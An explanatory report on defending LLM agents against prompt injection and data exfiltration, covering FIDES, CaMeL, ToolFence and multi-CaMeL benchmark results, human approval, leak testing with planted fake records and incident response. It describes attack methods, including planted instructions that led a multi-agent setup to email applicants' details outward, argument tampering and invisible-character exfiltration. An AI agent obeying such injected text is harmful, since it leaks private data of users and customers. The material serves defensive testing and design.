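Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. After they removed cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. When FIDES hid untrusted text but did not check tool calls, 21 succeeded, and when it also checked tool calls, none did.

The protection was expensive, though. This is the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

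| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each row, fell from about 82% for the ordinary agent to 52% for FIDES. The policy was meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as paying a bill by following instructions in a file. Others failed because GPT-4o confused the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, so part of the drop in completion should shrink as models improve.

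CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran it on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max. The attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%, and tasks took about 13 times as long. The researchers were promoting a rival system and may not have tuned CaMeL as well as its developers would have.

Newer models seem to complete more of their tasks under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests included no policies on where data may go, so a company that added such policies could see a larger drop.

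### Successors in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argued that these comparisons are unfair to secure agents because benchmarks let ordinary agents act freely, whereas in practice those agents ask a person before doing anything important. They instead counted the tasks each agent could complete without any approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1% because it takes the policies into account when planning.

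CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take, then uses a model checker to test a rule against all of them. For example, a rule might forbid sending email to an address taken from untrusted text. If a path breaks the rule, the planner gets that path as feedback and tries again. This catches the problem before the agent has spent ten minutes searching. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

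ToolFence deals with attacks that call the correct tool but alter its arguments. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, an attacker's message may change only the account number. ToolFence therefore turns the user's request into permissions for particular arguments, so that the account number must come from the named file. In one test with a Llama model, removing these argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

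With ToolFence, an agent using Qwen3-max completed 64.3% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, two percentage points fewer than the unprotected agent, and ToolFence stopped every attack. Part of ToolFence's flexibility comes from a separate model that can grant permissions missing from the original list, though the researchers say this model may grant permissions that are too broad. Attackers who spread their instructions over several records still succeeded in 29.4% of long tasks, compared with 35.2% against CaMeL.

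Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents working together can leak private data even when each has its own copy of CaMeL. They gave one agent a database, another the messaging tools and a third the job of coordinating them. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator didn't follow it, but pasted the retrieved text into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outside address.

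Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is small, but every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL had used the gap that multi-CaMeL was designed to close.

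### What the guarantees assume

Such a guarantee holds only if the labels are right. To test FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has no such set of known attacks to guide its labeling. If it marks the customer database as trusted and forgets that a public web form writes to one field, an attack through that field will pass every check.

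CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user's request, the planning model and the tools. A poisoned tool description goes directly to the planner, and when Li, Cao and Xiao tested CaMeL against such descriptions, 12.3% of attacks succeeded. The user's request can also contain hostile text. In a separate test of ToolFence's strictest permissions, the few attacks that succeeded all came from one banking task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. An employee who pastes a stranger's email into the chat window creates the same problem, because the system then labels the stranger's words as trusted.

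Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that the agent copies from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent uses, in what order or how quickly. For example, if the assistant searches the web for advice on penalty clauses only when a contract contains one, anyone who sees the search learns that the contract has a penalty clause, even though no words from it left the company. Preventing this would mean banning almost every outside call after the agent has read anything private.

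Bugs can weaken the guarantee further. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it.

### Leaks through a permitted email

Suppose a salesperson asks the assistant to reply to a customer with the information the customer wants. The salesperson chose both the action and the recipient, so the email passes the trust check. But the model that drafts the reply has to read the customer's message, and hidden instructions in that message could make the model add other private data from its input, perhaps encoded in invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this attack on assistants that plan in advance or use two models.

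If an email needs to pass only one of the two checks, this one goes out. The reply that accidentally mentions another customer's discount also goes out, because the salesperson asked for a reply. Requiring both checks stops both leaks, as long as the other customer's contract doesn't list this customer as a reader.

Email sent outside the company should therefore have to pass both checks. This will block many legitimate replies, because few internal documents list customers as permitted readers. Someone must then decide whether to release the information.

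### Who may release data

A release can change either label. Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted, and declassification adds permitted readers.

Endorsement can save a lot of interruptions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks for the agent. A person can approve ten actions or endorse the email once. They left declassification out of Prudentia because whether something should be shared depends on the situation, which a person can judge better when approving a particular message.

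When a single endorsement covers ten actions, one careless click can also authorise them all. The person has to see all the text the model will receive, including any white text on a white background, or they will endorse instructions they never read.

The person who requests a task may not have the authority to release the data. For example, a salesperson may be allowed to read another customer's contract but not to share it. Whoever is responsible for that contract should decide whether to share it, and each approval should cover only one message to one recipient so that it doesn't become a standing permission.

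### When the Rule of Two calls for a person

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a simpler policy that requires a person's approval or another reliable check when a session combines untrusted input, private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

The rule in effect gives the whole session one label. It is much easier to apply than information-flow control because nobody has to label documents or build an interpreter, but it is also much less precise. Preparing the customer call involves all three properties, so the salesperson would have to approve the email even if the assistant had read nothing suspicious.

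Meta also allows an agent to make a one-way switch from web access to private records partway through a session. This resembles OpenAI's advice to finish web research before opening private files. Hostile text from the web stays in the agent's context after the switch, but the agent cannot send the records out.

### How carefully people check

All these designs eventually leave some decisions to a person, and there is little direct evidence that people make them well. Li, Cao and Xiao write that users accept the vast majority of permission requests, but give no figure. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 is malicious, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of them, nearly as many as someone who approves everything without reading it. The share of malicious requests that people reject would be more useful, but none of the agent tests described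 here measured it. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop harmful actions.

Users may approve a data leak even when they are asked to confirm the action. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, which found that people who often see security prompts start approving them without much thought. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even an attentive person may miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that checking an email through a voice assistant is harder than reading it on a screen. Meta says its own rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

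Asking for approval less often should help, and labels make this possible, which is one of the best arguments for them. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19 and Prudentia about 17, because code could approve the rest. Each remaining request deserves more attention, and the labels can show the reviewer who wrote the text behind it and which recipient lacks permission.

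For the company assistant, the decisions might be divided like this:

| What the assistant is about to do | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Email a colleague whom the employee named | Code, if the email passes either check |
| Send a customer material that the customer may already read | Code, if the email passes both checks |
| Send a customer anything else | The person responsible for the source document |
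| Act on an instruction or address found in an email | The employee, after seeing who wrote it |
| Send many customers' records outside the company | Code, which always refuses |

The action in the last row has no approval button, because one hasty click could expose the whole database. An employee with a good reason to send such a file can attach it in an ordinary mail program, where the assistant has no part in choosing the file or the recipient.

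## Testing an agent and watching it in use

Under the company assistant's rules, code must always block attempts to send many customers' records outside the company. Someone has to check that it does, by testing it before launch and monitoring the live system afterwards.

### Stating what the attacker can do

A leak rate means little unless the reader knows what access the attacker had. A stranger who can only send email has far less influence than a supplier who controls one of the agent's tools. The test plan for the company assistant might look like this, with illustrative limits:

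| Attacker | Access in the test | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Sends 50 emails, never sees an answer | A private record reaches a server or mailbox outside the company |
| Customer | Writes support tickets that enter the document index, sees replies | The customer learns something about another customer |
| Employee | Has an ordinary login, asks 200 questions | The employee gets a forbidden record, or more permitted ones than the role needs |
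| Tool supplier | Controls a tool's description and results | The tool receives data it doesn't need |
| Nobody | Staff give the assistant ordinary tasks | Private data reaches someone not entitled to it |

The last row covers accidents such as the misplaced customer discount, which a test made up only of attacks would miss.

Testers should write these definitions before the first run, or they will be tempted to explain away awkward results. Gibney did this in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, which put harmless and hostile emails through one summarising program and judged the results by criteria fixed in advance. The program had no protection, so its total failure is weak evidence of how a defended product would perform, but the test design is worth copying.

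### Planting marked fake records

The tester then puts records in every private source: a customer in the database, a contract in the document index, a message in the mailbox and an exchange in the chat history. The records are invented, so leaking them harms nobody. If each record appears in only one source and one test run, a tester who finds a leaked record knows which source and run it came from.

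The security company Dragos used this idea on a large scale, as Moore (2026) describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Its researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake keys for Amazon's cloud, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The keys belonged to an empty account, so anyone who tried one gained nothing and revealed which prompt it came from.

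Use of a fake key is stronger evidence of theft than a visit to a marked address. The article's Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports that the model developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had copied addresses out of some customers' requests and automatically opened some of them. Such a visit shows that data went somewhere unexpected, but not that a thief has it. An untouched marker does not rule out theft, because a thief can read a record without using the key or opening the address.

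Each fake record for the company assistant should contain a marked address, a fake key and an invented fact, such as a 17.3% discount for a customer who doesn't exist. The invented fact lets the tester recognise a leak even if the agent rewords the record.

### Planting instructions and counting what gets out

At every entry point, the tester also plants instructions that tell the agent to send a fake record to a server the company controls. Some should read like ordinary business mail, because EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier that way. Others should be hidden in parts of a page that people don't see. About 70% of the injections Khodayari and Acharya found on the web were in page code that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata.

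After each run, the tester checks the answer and every outgoing channel, and counts the run as a leak if a fake record got out through any of them. A program can search for the exact markers, even if they are in a common encoding or the agent has split them across several requests.

Paraphrases need a different check because exact matching missed some of the leaks in Huang and colleagues' tests. The tester gives a language model only what left the system and asks it a question about the fake record, such as what discount the customer gets. If the model answers correctly, the record leaked. A person should review a sample of these results, including runs marked as clean.

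It also helps to record how far each attack got. An attack can fail because the search never returned the planted text, because the model ignored it, or because code blocked the request. In the first case, a slightly different question may return the planted text.

As in AgentDojo, every run should include an ordinary task, so that the tester can measure completed work with and without an attack.

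### What zero successes prove

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Rall and colleagues made 1,068 attempts against each model. If none succeeded against a model, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.28%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. A tester would need 2,995 attempts without a success to bring the bound below 0.1%.

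Even a very low rate doesn't protect against a persistent attacker. At a true rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An agent that blocks all 1,068 attacks in a test could still have a failure rate of 0.28%. At that rate, someone who sends a thousand emails has a 94% chance of stealing data at least once.

The real position is usually worse, because test attacks resemble one another. Rall and colleagues' attempts came from 89 templates in 12 versions each. If a model resists one version, it will probably resist some of the others for the same reason. A rough correction replaces *n* with an effective number of attempts:

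*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of versions per template, and *ρ* measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

| *ρ* | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,068 | 0.28% |
| 0.3 | 248 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 89 | 3.3% |

If no attack succeeds, a test can't show which row applies, because estimating *ρ* requires variation in the results. New attack ideas are more useful than new wordings of old ones, so collecting more attacks from the web may not help much. In Khodayari and Acharya's collection of 15,387 injections, 54 templates accounted for 95%.

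The bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, so no such correction covers an attacker who adapts. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes two automated ways to adapt an attack. One adds random pieces of text to an injection, keeps those that raise the chance of success, and repeats until the attack works. The other rewrites the injection in ordinary language and needs to see only the target's replies. A company should run at least one adaptive attacker with a fixed number of attempts and report how many scenarios it broke within that limit.

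### Choosing between two versions

Suppose the company has two versions of its assistant. Version A chooses each step freely, and code blocks web requests to unknown sites. Version B also labels data and checks every outgoing email against the labels. Before testing, the company sets three conditions: the assistant must leak no fake records in attack runs, leak data in at most 1% of ordinary tasks, and complete at least 75% of ordinary tasks. All the numbers are invented.

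| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, out of 400 | 352 (88%) | 308 (77%) |
| Ordinary tasks that leaked, out of 400 | 12 (3%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Attack runs in which planted text reached the model, out of 600 | 540 | 540 |
| Attack runs in which the model tried to send a fake record out | 44 | 41 |
| Attack runs in which a fake record got out | 3 | 0 |

Version A fails two of the conditions. All three thefts used a link in a saved file, which a scanning service opened several minutes later. The developers could close that route and test again, but Version A would still leak too often in ordinary work.

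Version A's extra usefulness doesn't make up for its extra leaks. Per 1,000 ordinary tasks, it completes 110 more than Version B and leaks 25 more times. If each unfinished task takes up ten minutes of an employee's time, Version A saves 1,100 minutes, or 44 minutes for every additional leak. Telling one customer about another's discount could easily hurt the company more than losing 44 minutes of an employee's time.

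Version B passes narrowly. Two leaks in 400 tasks give a 95% upper bound of about 1.6%, so the true rate could be above the 1% limit. The attack result of zero out of 600 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because code had to block a theft in only 41 runs. If those 41 attempts were independent, zero failures give an upper bound of about 7%.

The company can test the blocking code without the model. A small program can send the code thousands of forbidden tool calls, covering every combination of source, channel and recipient type. If the code blocks them all, the company could reasonably give Version B to a small group of employees and keep counting accidental leaks before offering it to everyone.

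### What attackers have planted so far

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each published a report on instructions injected into public web pages. Google found a small number aimed at stealing data, but they were crude, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. The number of injections it classed as malicious rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from a very small base.

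*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a Forcepoint report by Sewani, covers injections found on live sites. One was written to obtain an API key, and another to make an agent with payment access send $5,000. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique. The API key case is weaker evidence for this, because the text also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest.

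| Report | Injections found | Aimed at taking data | Confirmed thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No total given | "A small number" | None reported |
| Sewani | 10 | 1 | None reported |
| Khodayari and Acharya | 15,387 | 13 | None reported |

Of the 13 in the last row, nine asked for the model's instructions and only four for secrets.

All three searches relied on well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They would probably have missed a page written like EchoLeak's email, so the crude style of their results is partly due to the search method.

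Khodayari and Acharya also tested 13 models on web pages containing injections. The models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. Many document indexes strip out that structure, so a RAG agent's rate may be closer to the higher figure. But the task was to summarise a page, and the test didn't measure data theft.

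Some injection attempts are clearly criminal. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports that in December 2025 researchers found a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working against a deployed ad checker. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools to attack agents with injected instructions.

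Instructions that ask an agent for private data can also come from a reputable company. In December 2026, a developer found that error messages from Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool contained instructions asking AI agents for the user's login name, email address and code repository, as well as the agent's task and operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba called this a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. Tests should still include such instructions in error messages from trusted tools, because a filter based on the sender's reputation would let them through.

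The lack of a confirmed theft is weak reassurance, because stolen prompts can go unnoticed for a long time. At least three AI providers in the Dragos study showed signs of a breach, and all three learned of it from the researchers. These were breaches of the providers themselves and are not known to have involved prompt injection.

### What to log and when to raise an alert

To reconstruct a leak, an investigator needs to know what the agent read, what it did next and where the data went. For every step, the company assistant should log:

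- the user, the task and the exact model version
- each retrieved item, with its source, its author and the search that returned it
- each tool call, with its full arguments and the result
- the destination, including the account as well as the domain
- any approval, with the text that the person saw

Searching these logs for suspicious phrases would produce many false alarms, because people also use those phrases when writing about attacks. Khodayari and Acharya searched a web archive for such phrases, and fewer than half of the 27,860 matches were injections.

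Sequences of actions are more useful. A rule that looks for outside text followed by a database search and an email would still fire on every customer call, since that is how the assistant prepares for one. Good rules look for a mismatch with the task:

| Sequence | What it may mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text, then records of a customer the task didn't mention | Planted text changed the search | The employee wanted a comparison |
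| Outside text, then a blocked outgoing request | The model obeyed, and code stopped it | An email contained an ordinary link |
| Many requests to one site, with slightly different addresses | Data is leaving in small pieces | The agent is paging through results |
| Outside text, then a new entry in memory | The agent saved a planted instruction | The employee asked it to remember something |
| A fake record in outgoing traffic | Something is leaking | The company is running a test |

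A blocked request should trigger an alert even though no data leaked. It may mean that a hostile document is already in a private source, and the next attempt could use a route that nobody has blocked.

### Logs are also a private source

Full logs collect salaries, contracts and customer messages in one place, often without the access permissions that protected the originals. Dragos found a resale market for AI services in which sellers could read and keep customers' prompts from their request logs. Security records can cause the same problem. MiniMax's monitoring stored web addresses even from requests that OpenRouter, the service that forwarded them, had marked for zero retention, meaning the provider shouldn't routinely keep them.

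The company assistant should have no access to its own logs, and neither should most employees. Investigators need the full text for recent events, but after perhaps 30 days the company could keep only item numbers, destinations and times. Investigators can use an item number to find the original document, if its permissions allow. A leak discovered after six months will be harder to reconstruct, however, especially if someone has changed or deleted the document.

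### First steps after a suspected leak

1. Cancel every password, key and token that may have leaked.
2. Stop the agent's running tasks and close its outgoing channels.
3. Save copies of the logs, the hostile item and the agent's memory before anyone cleans them up.
4. Remove the hostile item from the source, the index, saved files and memory, and find every other session that retrieved it.
5. List the data that may have left. Until the logs show otherwise, this means everything that was in the model's input, not just what appeared in one intercepted request.
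6. Tell the people responsible for the records and for legal notices, who decide which customers and authorities to inform.

Keys come first because thieves use them quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers from which someone stole 53 fake cloud credentials over six days and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft. No person can react that fast, so it is better to keep working keys out of any document the agent can retrieve.

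If the leak happened at a supplier, the company may never learn exactly what the thief took. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised affected customers to treat any confidential information they had sent to those models as leaked, and to revoke exposed keys and passwords.

Before reopening a channel, the company should add the attack to its test set and rerun the whole set. OpenRouter followed a similar rule after the Dragos report. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it dropped three providers, notified customers who might be affected, and removed 125 model endpoints from its zero-retention list. Those endpoints must pass a check before returning to the list.

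The tests need repeating even when nothing has gone wrong. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that a company can't solve injection once and forget about it. For the company assistant, a new model, a new tool or a change to the number of search results should each trigger a full test, because any of them can make earlier results out of date.
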